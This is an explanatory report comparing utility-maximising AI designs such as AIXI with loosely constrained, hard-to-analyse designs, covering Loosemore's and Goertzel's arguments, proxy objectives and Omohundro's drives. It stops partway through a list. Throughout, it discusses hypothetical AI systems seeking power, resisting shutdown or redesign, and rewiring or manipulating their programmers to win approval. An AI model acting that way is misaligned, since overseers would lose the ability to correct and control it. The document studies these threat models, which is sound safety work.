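# Are AI agent designs that are hard to analyse safer than utility maximisers?

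## What is being compared

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about how far an AI agent's design determines the danger it poses. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Much of the early theory dealt with utility maximisers, agents that score every possible outcome and take the action with the best expected score. That theory predicts disasters once such agents become capable enough. Some researchers conclude that developers should instead build agents from many loosely interacting parts. Critics reply that these agents look safer only because nobody can work out how they would fail.

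Suppose a developer must choose between two designs for an agent that will manage a large computer network. One is a planner with an explicit goal. Analysts have studied its specification and concluded that, given enough ability, it would take over extra machines and block attempts to switch it off. The other is made of many small parts that adjust to one another. The analysts have tried to study it in the same way but have found no failings, because nobody can tell what it will do until somebody runs it.

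A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong. A design's known risk is the harm from failure modes that somebody has identified, and its unknown risk is the harm from the rest. The planner has a large known risk and some unknown risk, since the analysts may have missed something. The mass of small parts has no known risk, so its total risk could be anywhere from nil to enormous.

### Utility functions and maximisers

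A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The rule can be very short. *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the transcript of a Stanford talk in which Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron. The robot's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

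Actions seldom guarantee an outcome, so the agent also needs a way to score actions. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act leads to that outcome. For an action $a$, possible outcomes $o$ and a utility function $u$:

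$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

The same MIRI talk gives the example of a choice between one million dollars for certain and a 90% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to nothing, 10 to one million and 20 to five million. The certain million has an expected utility of 10 and the gamble has 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, so the agent gambles. An agent that assigns only 11 to five million gets 9.9 for the gamble and takes the certain million. Neither agent has made a mistake, since utility need not be proportional to money, and the theory determines the choice only once the utilities are specified.

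Maximising expected utility rules out some combinations of choices. One example uses two pairs of options. The first pair is a certain one million or a 90% chance of five million. The second pair halves those chances, giving a 50% chance of one million or a 45% chance of five million. This halves both expected utilities, so their order stays the same. Yet most people, Yudkowsky reports, take the certain million from the first pair and the 45% chance from the second. No utility function produces both choices. If a coin toss is what halves the chances, someone who holds to both choices will pay a penny to switch options before the toss and, if they win it, another penny to switch back.

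A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. In this report, the term covers only agents that choose by comparing the expected results of different actions under a fixed scoring rule and selecting the best. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees does not count, because it does not compare the expected results of different actions. A looser usage includes any agent whose behaviour can be described as maximising utility, which covers nearly every design. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an "agent" that does nothing fits this description if the outcome "it did nothing" is given a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0.

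Even on the strict reading, maximising comes in degrees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of imperfect choice that researchers use mostly for people. In this model, the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, EU(c))$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent takes the better option. A maximiser is the extreme case, as $\beta$ grows without limit. With scores of 10 and 18, as above, an agent with $\beta = 0$ chooses each option half the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gambles about 69% of the time, and at $\beta = 1$ more than 99.9% of the time.

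### AIXI: exact on paper, impossible to run

At the far end of that scale stands AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, it could look ahead through every course of action and take the best one. AIXI is a rule for an agent that starts out ignorant:

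1. Treat every computer program that could be producing the observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the environment.
2. Give a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output does not match what has happened so far.
4. For each available action, add up the future rewards that the surviving programs predict, by weight, on the assumption that the agent goes on choosing as well as it can. Take the action with the highest total.

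For cycle $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ cycles, with actions $a$, observations $o$ and rewards $r$, all of this fits into one expression:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $q$ is a program and $U$ is a universal computer, a machine able to run any program. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls the model "completely and essentially uniquely defined". It is only "essentially" unique because some choices remain open, such as which universal computer to use.

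Nobody can run AIXI. Its rule depends on the output of every program, and no procedure can determine in general whether a given program will ever halt, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved the stronger result that finite computation cannot even approximate AIXI's choices. This is partly because finding out that two actions have exactly the same value may take forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter constructed such an agent, and an ordinary computer can approximate it step by step, though with no way to tell how close the approximation is. Hutter's reduced version of AIXI considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$. Its computing time grows as $t \cdot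 2^l$, and for programs of 100 bits $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$.

Researchers still use AIXI as a theoretical tool. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe it as mathematically well understood, but say that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell anyone how to build a modern combustion engine. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also uses AIXI as a mathematical model of advanced agents.

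Theorists often draw unwelcome conclusions from the model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they gave it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar case about reward maximisation in general. When people call maximisers "known" to be dangerous, they are relying on this kind of argument. Wyeth and Hutter are right to say "arguably", because the conclusion comes from reasoning about an idealised agent, not from observed accidents.

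### What it takes to analyse a design

When people call AIXI easy to analyse, they could mean at least three things: that its goal can be read, that its behaviour can be derived, or that its workings can be inspected. A design can have one of these features without the others.

An agent's goal is readable if someone who studies the design can state that goal. The cauldron robot's goal can be written in one line, and AIXI's is the term $r_k + \cdots + r_m$.

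Derivable behaviour is much rarer. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets a demanding standard for environments that theorists might want to reason about rigorously. For each goal an agent might have there, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a near-optimal strategy and prove that it is near-optimal. Simple decision problems and some variants of poker meet this standard, but the real world does not, and neither does a Newtonian simulation of it. So someone can read AIXI's goal in its definition and still have no way to list what it would do in an actual warehouse.

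Observers can still make a weaker kind of prediction, about the outcome an agent will reach. In the MIRI talk, Yudkowsky observes that predicting a strong chess program's exact moves would require playing as well as the program does, yet anybody can predict that it will beat a human opponent. As an agent becomes more able, observers grow less sure of its individual actions and more sure that it will reach an outcome it ranks highly. Theorists make this kind of prediction about maximisers. They predict the sort of result the agent would bring about, including harmful results, but not the steps it would take.

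That weaker kind is also the one that matters for safety, so a design counts as analysable here if people can work out from its description, before anyone runs it, how it will behave and how it can fail. It counts as opaque if it is so hard to analyse that people learn its behaviour mainly by running it.

A design can be fully open to inspection and still be hard to analyse. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. The network's developers have every one of these numbers and can copy the system, halt it or run it again on the same input, but none of the numbers is labelled with its purpose. Having this access is not the same as having an analysis, though it may help somebody produce one later.

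### Two properties, four kinds of design

Whether a design maximises and whether anyone can analyse it are different questions, and all four combinations of answers have plausible occupants.

| | Analysable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximiser** | AIXI | A trained network that has learned a goal and plans towards it |
| **Not a maximiser** | A quantilizer | A human brain; a swarm relaxation system |

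A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by utility. It has a utility function but does not maximise it, and its selection rule is short enough to support proofs. The human brain is in the other column. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount that psychologists have long found that people settle for good enough and rely on rules of thumb, and the pair of gambles above is further evidence of this. Swarm relaxation intelligence, listed beside the brain, is the AI researcher Richard Loosemore's name for a system of many interacting elements that settles into states satisfying many weak constraints. The trained network in the upper right is the conjectural entry. Training might produce a network that compares outcomes by a score of its own that nobody wrote down.

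The boundary between the columns is not sharp, and placing AIXI on the left makes maximisers look a little easier to analyse than they would be in practice. Any maximiser that could actually be run would be an approximation, and replacing AIXI's sum over all programs with a trained predictor moves the design to the right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that many deployed systems, such as deep reinforcement learning agents, are too approximate to analyse fully with expected utility theory. They prefer to reason from the particular training process or algorithm that produced a system.

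In the MIRI talk, Yudkowsky defends the idealised approach with another chess example. In 1950 Claude Shannon set out how to play perfectly given unlimited computing power, and 47 years later the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Yudkowsky argues that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it. Assuming unlimited computing power also makes ideas simple enough for a critic to show that they are wrong. The two positions can be reconciled, because studying an idealised agent helps researchers discover failure modes but gives little evidence of how often a real machine would exhibit them.

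The question is usually whether designs that are hard to analyse are safer than maximisers. This compares the upper left cell of the table with the lower right, so both the ease of analysis and whether the design maximises change at once. Suppose analysts have found five failure modes in AIXI and none in a swarm system. The swarm may have fewer because it does not maximise anything, or it may have as many or more that analysts have no method for finding. We would expect the same counts in either case.

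Comparisons are more informative when the designs differ in only one property. AIXI and a quantilizer can both be analysed, so if the quantilizer turns out to be safer, its selection rule is a credible explanation. Comparing AIXI with a network that has learned to maximise tests the effect of being hard to analyse. The network might have all of AIXI's failure modes even if nobody could list any of them in advance. In that case, the lack of known failure modes would reflect only the limits of the analysts' knowledge.

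The leading AI systems of 2026 are all opaque. They are neural networks called transformers. Genewein and colleagues describe the usual recipe, in which developers first train a network to predict human-generated text and other data, then adjust it in several further stages, some of which use reinforcement learning (training by reward). Nobody can derive from this recipe what the resulting system will do. Genewein and colleagues count even how increases in scale lead to new capabilities among the main uncertainties.

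The training recipe also leaves open whether the resulting system maximises anything. Predicting text does not in itself require a goal in the world. Reward-based training is more likely to produce one, and Genewein and colleagues note that over the past year the later stages of training, which often use artificial reward-based tasks, have begun to match and overtake the prediction stage in their use of computing power. They consider it an open question how far such models learn to make decisions implicitly, so it is uncertain whether today's systems belong with the maximisers in the upper right or with the brain and the swarm below.

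## The argument that loosely constrained designs are safer

Richard Loosemore believes that swarm relaxation systems would be stable and that the maximisers in AI disaster stories could never work. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argues that these stories all assume one type of design, and that this type contains a contradiction no intelligent machine could tolerate.

The nanny of the title is an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness. It decides that the easiest method is to put everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and does so over their protests. Loosemore objects that the nanny in this story is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet has an idea of benevolence that would make people question the sanity of any human who proposed it. He also criticises Steve Omohundro's prediction that goal-driven systems will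 resist shutdown and grab resources, and a long-debated story about smiling faces.

### The dispute about smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines whose goals would be based on human happiness. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which developers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then make its output the goal of a very capable AI. The AI behaves well during development. Later it learns to build things at the scale of molecules, finds that the network also classifies tiny pictures of smiley faces as smiling, and fills the galaxy with them.

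Hibbard answered in 2006 that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky later replied, in a passage Loosemore quotes at length, that even a million training examples may not teach the network to exclude every object other than a smiling human face that the AI could one day make. Even if they did, he argued, the AI would still turn all available matter into smiling human faces. He thought his critics were imagining a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and corrects the programmers' mistakes.

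Hibbard's objection concerns what the AI can recognise, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about what it pursues. A machine can tell two things apart even if the part that sets its goal scores them the same, so the objection fails against the machine Yudkowsky described. A commenter on Loosemore's argument has since pointed out that Hibbard later gave up the proposal.

Loosemore sides with Hibbard and suggests that designers could add checking code, which compares what the AI plans to do with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. He later posted a longer version of *The Maverick Nanny with a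 Dopamine Drip* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In it, he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other instruction, when a designer could rank it lower.

Yudkowsky is right if approval is a quantity to maximise, because rewiring the programmers is an excellent way to get it. Loosemore is right if every plan must be approved before the AI acts on it, because that includes the plan to rewire them. The difficulty is then what the machine counts as asking and as approval. In the LessWrong discussion, Loosemore said the AI would ask whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them, and would canvass a sample of people about any plan that used force. He expected it to class psychological manipulation as force without a special rule, because the two share features such as deception and harm. His questioner replied with a problem that the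 smile detector also had: an AI could learn a concept that matches the human one in a great many examples but differs in some important case.

### Canonical Logical AI and swarm relaxation

Loosemore thinks these stories seem plausible only because their authors have a particular architecture in mind. He calls it Canonical Logical AI. Loosemore contrasts it with swarm relaxation on four main points:

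| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm relaxation intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic elements** | Symbols that each stand for something in the world | Elements that may have no clear meaning one by one |
| **Inside an element** | Nothing active that could make combinations unpredictable | Active machinery, so that groups have properties of their own |
| **How it reaches a conclusion** | Logical rules applied to statements with a degree of truth | Elements change state to satisfy weak constraints between them |
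| **Goals** | Explicit goal statements and an expected utility function to maximise | Spread through the same web of constraints as the thinking |

The left-hand column describes the core of the system. Loosemore allows the system to have other parts, such as a neural network for vision. The core is both a maximiser and analysable, and he changes both properties at once in the right-hand column.

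A weak constraint is one that the system tries to satisfy but may break if enough others point the other way. Loosemore gives no equations, but a textbook version of such a network is simple. Each element $i$ is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = 0$), and a weight $w_{ij}$ is positive if elements $i$ and $j$ support each other and negative if they conflict. The elements take turns, and each one switches whenever that increases the total agreement:

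$$A = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Suppose one element stands for the dopamine plan. An element for "raises measured happiness" supports it with weight 5, and ten others, such as "people object" and "this uses force", oppose it with weight −1 each. If all eleven are on, turning on the plan changes $A$ by 5 − 10 = −5, so the plan stays off, although the support would outweigh any one objection alone.

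This network is not a utility maximiser in the strict sense, although it does increase $A$. $A$ measures how well the network's own elements fit together, whereas a utility function scores outcomes in the world, and the network stops at the first state that no single switch would improve. A large network of this kind could still form goals and plan how to reach them, since people do both and Loosemore counts people as swarm relaxation systems.

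### Must a maximiser believe itself infallible?

Loosemore's case centres on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He says the disaster stories assume a machine that reaches a conclusion and then cannot consider that its reasoning was wrong. But any intelligent machine, he argues, would know that its abstract concepts are fuzzy, its probabilities contain errors, new information can overturn its beliefs, engineers keep revising its methods, and limited computing time cuts its searches short. The machine in these stories would therefore know that it is fallible but act as though it were not. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could work this way, let alone a superintelligent one.

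The longer version also argues that if the nanny ignores overwhelming evidence against the dopamine plan, it has probably ignored such evidence throughout its existence. It would then be hard to explain how it became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

The most direct reply came from Furcas, a commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, who agreed that the doctrine is crazy but denied that Yudkowsky believes it. On Furcas's account, the nanny listens to the protests, understands them and learns that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. This changes little, because they never gave it the goal of doing what they want.

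The formula for expected utility shows why this is possible. Evidence changes the probabilities $P(o \mid a)$ but not the utilities $u(o)$. Suppose the nanny's utility is the number of people with high dopamine, and it gives the plan a 95% chance of working on all eight billion people and a 5% chance of working on nobody. The plan's expected utility is 7.6 billion. When the programmers protest, the nanny becomes almost certain that they meant something else. It also sees that they may interfere, so it lowers the chance of success to 90%, which reduces the plan's expected utility to 7.2 billion. If leaving people alone has an expected utility of one billion, the nanny still goes ahead with the plan.

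Furcas's reply also answers the argument from history. A machine that ignored evidence about how the world works would stay stupid, but the nanny does not ignore such evidence. Its values are mistaken from a human point of view, and that need not slow its learning.

Loosemore rejected this, telling Furcas that Omohundro had agreed without hesitation, at the workshop where Loosemore presented the paper, that the doctrine was implicit in the AI systems under discussion. Elsewhere, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* defines the doctrine more narrowly. An AI follows it if it enforces the literal reading of a goal statement despite a mass of evidence that its action conflicts with the goal's purpose. Loosemore's example was a gardening AI whose planner concludes with certainty that it should pick strawberries with a flamethrower. The AI knows that this will leave smears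 of charcoal, and it can hear the people in the kitchen protesting. If it goes ahead anyway, Loosemore argues, it is acting as though its planner could never be wrong, whatever it believes. He suggested that a sensible design would switch to a safe mode.

The strawberry example combines two faults. If the goal is edible strawberries in the kitchen, the flamethrower plan fails to achieve it, and a competent planner would reject the plan. If the goal only requires the strawberries to leave the plants, the plan succeeds, and the cook's anger gives the AI no reason to reject it. The nanny example is the second kind of case. Another participant suggested that Loosemore's real target was goal infallibility. A maximiser can doubt everything it believes about the world and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken. One commenter pointed out that people, similarly, can work out what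 evolution shaped them to do and happily act against it.

So a maximiser does not need to believe itself infallible, and the contradiction Loosemore describes does not arise. His argument does show, more modestly, that designers choose whether to give a machine a fixed goal, separate from everything it learns. They could instead build a machine that treats its goal statement as evidence of what they want, and the programmers' protests would then count against its plan. Some of Loosemore's defenders in the discussion argued that this is the more natural way to build an AI, because keeping the goals separate takes extra work. Their opponents answered that connecting goals to knowledge is not enough, since the machine must also learn the right meanings of the words in its goals.

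### What seven billion minds can show

Loosemore also argues that no logical AI system works at or near human level, whereas people, whom he classes as swarm relaxation intelligences, number about seven billion. He thinks it odd to call the behaviour of such logical systems inevitable when none exist.

It is a fair warning against talk of inevitability, but it is weaker as evidence for swarms, because the longer version of *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* concedes that nobody had built a complete AI on swarm relaxation principles either. His evidence is one natural example, the human brain, repeated seven billion times with small variations. Human brains share an evolutionary history and a childhood among other humans, and either might explain human decency better than weak constraints do. An artificial swarm could have weak constraints without that history or childhood.

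The example of humans is not entirely reassuring. A commenter observed that some of the seven billion will kill you because you got in their way, or for fun. Most people never kill anyone, but most also live among others of roughly equal strength who can resist, punish or outvote them. No human has ever been able to overpower everyone else combined, so human history doesn't show how a mind of this type would behave with the superhuman power that agents have in the disaster stories.

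Loosemore's count better supports a different claim. He also used it to suggest that intelligence comes more easily from designs like the brain than from formal logic, and he predicted that logical AI would always fall short of human intelligence. Today's leading neural networks are closer to his preferred class than to Canonical Logical AI, although they do not work by letting elements settle in the way he described. He was largely right about which family would advance, but that does not show the family is safe.

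### Many constraints and shared causes of failure

A logical AI with one badly written goal has a single point of failure. Loosemore expects a swarm to be much less vulnerable to this kind of failure, because its motivation takes so much context into account. In the LessWrong discussion, he said that thousands of constraints would have to fail simultaneously and independently before the system weighed a situation wrongly.

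This argument depends mostly on the objections failing independently. In the small network above, the plan has 5 points of support and ten objections worth 1 point each, so at least six objections must fail before it goes through. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the rest, the chance that six or more fail is about 1 in 6,800. But if the system learned all ten from the same source, such as what people say when asked, and that source is misleading one time in ten, then all ten fail together. The plan then goes through one time in ten, even though the diagram of the network would look the same in both cases.

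Spreading goals over many constraints can therefore make a system much safer, but it can also make it harder to see where the system might fail. A reviewer can read the nanny's one-line goal and object to it. To find a weakness shared by thousands of learned constraints, the reviewer would need to know where each came from and how they behave in situations that have not yet occurred. Designers who chose the constraints deliberately could at least try to draw them from separate sources, but if the constraints came from training, it may be that nobody knows how many separate sources there are.

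A critic in the discussion raised a second problem. He argued that even if every constraint works, the AI could still conclude that it should sterilise people with genetic disorders, or rewrite the minds of ethical minorities until nobody disagreed. Loosemore replied that the AI could reach such conclusions only by dropping a massive number of constraints, and that the critic had not explained why it would. The critic answered that it would drop none, because weak constraints can be outweighed by other constraints, and that intelligent people have reached every one of these conclusions.

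Loosemore compared the process to vision, in which thousands of clues settle into one interpretation of a scene and the mind quickly turns to any clue that does not fit. A vision system can train against the correct interpretation of a scene, but people disagree about what a good outcome is, so designers would first have to decide what the constraints should settle on. The critic instead compared the process to a market economy, which also combines the separate constraints of billions of people. Markets process a great deal of information, but few people would say they reliably avoid stupid results.

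### Would a bad maximiser repair itself?

Loosemore ends by predicting that a Canonical Logical AI, if somebody built one, would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system, with the checking code in as secure a place as possible. If so, even the worst-designed maximiser would become harmless. In the longer version, the engineers ask the AI to help with its own redesign, and it recommends the change to make itself more stable.

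This depends on the contradiction, which a maximiser does not need to have. A maximiser without it evaluates a proposed redesign by its present utility function, as it would any other action. The nanny expects 7.2 billion from carrying on. If it became a system that heeds protests, it would abandon the plan and expect one billion, so it has a strong reason to refuse. Knowing that its reasoning is fallible gives it a reason to improve that reasoning, which would make it better at pursuing the same goal.

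Even if the redesign did happen, or engineers built a machine with revisable goals from the start, the machine might not be safe. One commenter agreed with Loosemore that rigid goals are dangerous unless the designers state them perfectly, but warned that flexible goals are also dangerous because nobody can say what they will have become after many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving what the designers cared about, and nothing restores a loss, the chance of preserving it through a hundred rewrites is about 37%.

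Loosemore replied that his main point was about a machine that knows its rigid goals are leading to disaster, not about rigidity itself. He also thought that a well-designed motivation system would, beyond a certain point, stabilise itself by recognising and correcting its limitations. If he is right, the small errors in the calculation would not build up. But a self-correcting system needs a standard to correct itself against, and it can be very stable around the wrong values. Loosemore also said he was keeping most of his design private, because the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it powerful. Critics therefore could not check whether it would stabilise itself, or around which values. In his longer version, he forecasts that swarm relaxation systems will be "inherently stable in a way that is barely understood today".

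### Not known deadly

Another argument was about the burden of proof. Loosemore pointed out in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that the disaster stories assume engineers who did their best, so if he proposes a fix, his opponents cannot reply that the engineers might forget to use it. The reply was that the stories are only illustrations. Engineers can probably guard against any particular disaster once somebody has described it, but there may be a great many, and imagining exotic ones will not find them all.

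Loosemore said that his fix was general. In his view, all the disasters his opponents described came from machines that couldn't use large numbers of contextual constraints when judging a plan, so he proposed machines that use them routinely. He challenged his opponents to name a failure that such a machine would let through. That would be a reasonable challenge if the design could be analysed, but his was opaque and largely unpublished, so critics had little to analyse.

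A commenter on LessWrong argued that researchers do not understand the more complex designs well enough to say what they would do, which makes these designs "not known deadly, which is different from known not deadly". The commenter compared the interest in maximisers to searching where the light is. Out of a huge number of possible designs, researchers study agents like AIXI because they can reason about them. For the same reason, the commenter argued, anyone who wants an AI that is known to be good should choose it from a class that people understand.

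The comment also gives an example of what such reasoning can produce. An AI has the goal of maximising the number of dopamine molecules within a thousandth of a millimetre of a strand of human DNA, where human DNA means any strand that matches a particular 4-gigabyte file in at least 99.9% of places. A programmer could write this goal in terms of the positions of atoms. The AI would make vats of DNA and dopamine. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate every person and predict exactly how they would try to stop it, yet nothing in its memory would correspond to consent, or even to a human being.

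Loosemore could fairly say that no engineer would build this. The commenter agreed, but added that designers know to avoid it partly because people have warned for so long about what would happen. This reply answers Loosemore's complaint about unrealistic examples. It does not show that swarm systems have similar failures, and the commenter did not claim that it did.

### Goertzel's case for learning by experiment

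Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked on the open-source system OpenCog, had a similar preference for different reasons. He explained it in an October 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The Singularity Institute was later renamed MIRI. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity.

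Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this, so he reconstructed one from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile, so a roughly human-like set of values would soon turn into something hostile.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
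4. Unless its design is provably friendly, an AI that does this will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first plausible but doubted the rest. Human values have changed greatly over time and seemed robust to him. He thought rapid self-improvement was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He agreed that advanced AI could destroy humanity in the worst case, but objected to calling this outcome likely.

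He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on our current understanding of physics, which changes. It also needs an exact definition of safety, which nobody has. Even if both problems were solved, he expected such a proof to be possible only for designs that need impossible amounts of computing power, such as his own GOLEM design. He thought anyone working with realistic resources would have to build systems with a "nontrivial degree of fundamental unpredictability".

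Goertzel therefore wanted developers to build limited early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Researchers would develop theory from the results, and humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that guards against dangerous technology. He expected people to teach an AI values mainly by living and working with it.

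Two years later Goertzel debated these views with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a machine whose utility function is maximised by turning every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought the machine was unlikely to change this goal. Goertzel doubted that anyone could build it. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system would run partly on implicit processes that interact with its surroundings, and might naturally drift away from goals as stupid as this one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but said that his opponents had none either.

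Readers attacked the idea of a stupid goal. One accused Goertzel of assuming that any intelligent being would avoid goals that he found silly. When he later suggested that a superintelligence was unlikely to keep the goal of calculating the digits of pi, a reader pointed to the many humans who devote themselves to pi. This example shows that a capable mind can keep an odd interest, but not whether the interest could take over completely, since people who love pi also eat, sleep and have friends. The drift Goertzel described also worried Loosemore's critic. Goertzel expected it to lead away from terrible goals, but he gave no reason why it could not lead away from good ones.

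Goertzel had a better answer to the argument that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he recalls a class in which Muehlhauser's colleague Anna Salamon made this argument. Goertzel replied that nobody proposes to pick a mind at random. His plan was to give a roughly human-like system friendly-looking goals and bring it up with care. This avoids choosing a mind at random, although one reader objected that even a person-like AI need not have human values. Muehlhauser conceded that his institute had never published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him. Goertzel later conceded that he could argue only that OpenCog might plausibly turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, and that his confidence beyond that was intuition.

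The main objection to his programme is that an early system might improve itself too quickly for anyone to learn from it. He acknowledges this in his essay on the IEET site, but his answer depends on his expectation that progress will be gradual. If progress is faster than he expects, the experiments themselves would pose the danger they were meant to study.

Loosemore claims that loosely constrained designs are safer, whereas Goertzel's argument about unpredictability leads him to claim that they are the only capable designs anyone could feasibly build. If Goertzel is right, developers who insist on a proof may end up with no capable system. His argument gives no reason to expect the systems they can build to behave well, and he did not say that it did. He wanted the experiments to find out whether they would.

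## What is known to go wrong with a utility maximiser

Goertzel wanted to learn how AI systems fail by building small ones and watching them, whereas theorists who study maximisers have relied mostly on abstract arguments. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, an essay prompted by a 2019 conference, summarises their case that a very capable AI will act as though it maximises a utility function, because acting otherwise is irrational, and that nobody can write down a function that captures human values. On this view, an AI that optimises hard for any other function will seize control and leave little that people care about, and it will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it.

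These claims rest on different assumptions, so someone can accept that a powerful maximiser would be dangerous and still doubt that capable AI systems will be maximisers.

### Extreme outcomes under a proxy objective

A proxy objective is the measurable goal that designers give an agent in place of what they want. Suppose a hospital has 100 units of money to split between equipment, $a$, and staff, $b$. Its true value to patients is

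$$V = \sqrt{ab}, \qquad a + b = 100,$$

so scanners with nobody to run them are worth nothing. The designers tell an agent to maximise $a$, because equipment is easy to count.

| How the agent chooses the split | $a$ | $b$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the proxy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximises the true value | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Picks at random, with every split equally likely | varies | varies | 39.3 on average |

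The graph of $V$ against $a$ is a half circle of radius 50, so the random average is its area, about 3,927, divided by its width of 100, which gives 39.3. An agent that ignores the designers' instructions therefore does far better than one that follows them perfectly.

The proxy is useful up to a point, because more equipment makes the hospital better until equipment reaches 50 units. Suppose the hospital starts with 30 units of equipment and 70 of staff, for a true value of 45.8. An agent that can move only 20 units from staff to equipment produces the best possible split. An agent that can move 60 units leaves 90 for equipment and 10 for staff, and the true value falls to 30. If the agent can move everything, the true value falls to zero. Anyone who tested only the agent limited to 20 units would conclude that the proxy works very well.

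This failure happens only if the proxy leaves out something that matters, the agent can trade that thing away for more of the proxy, and the agent is powerful enough to trade away a lot of it. If the true value were $a + b$, every split would be worth 100 and the maximiser would do no harm. A rule reserving at least 20 units for staff would also help, since the maximiser would then reach a true value of 40. But designers can only write that rule if they know that the proxy leaves out the staff.

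Yudkowsky makes the same point about the cauldron robot in the MIRI talk. If the robot could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, its crude utility function would do little harm, because the outcome it ranks highest would also be the one we prefer. Problems arise when the robot can also do other things, such as pouring in bucket after bucket, because its function gives no weight to flooding the workshop, even though people care about that.

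The robot also has no reason to stop. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so another precaution might raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. That adds only 0.0009 to its expected utility, but a maximiser will take the precaution if nothing else in the function counts against it. This second fault arises only if the designers leave out a penalty for effort. If they subtracted 0.001 for each precaution, the robot would not take this one, but they would then have to set the right penalty for everything the robot might do.

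### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro's prediction, which Loosemore attacked, applies to almost any goal, unlike flooding, which is a mistake about one particular goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Other writers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the underlying claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.

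Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as the example. He predicts that a sufficiently powerful one would do the following:

- **Improve itself.** A better algorithm helps with every game from then on, so few other actions are worth as much.
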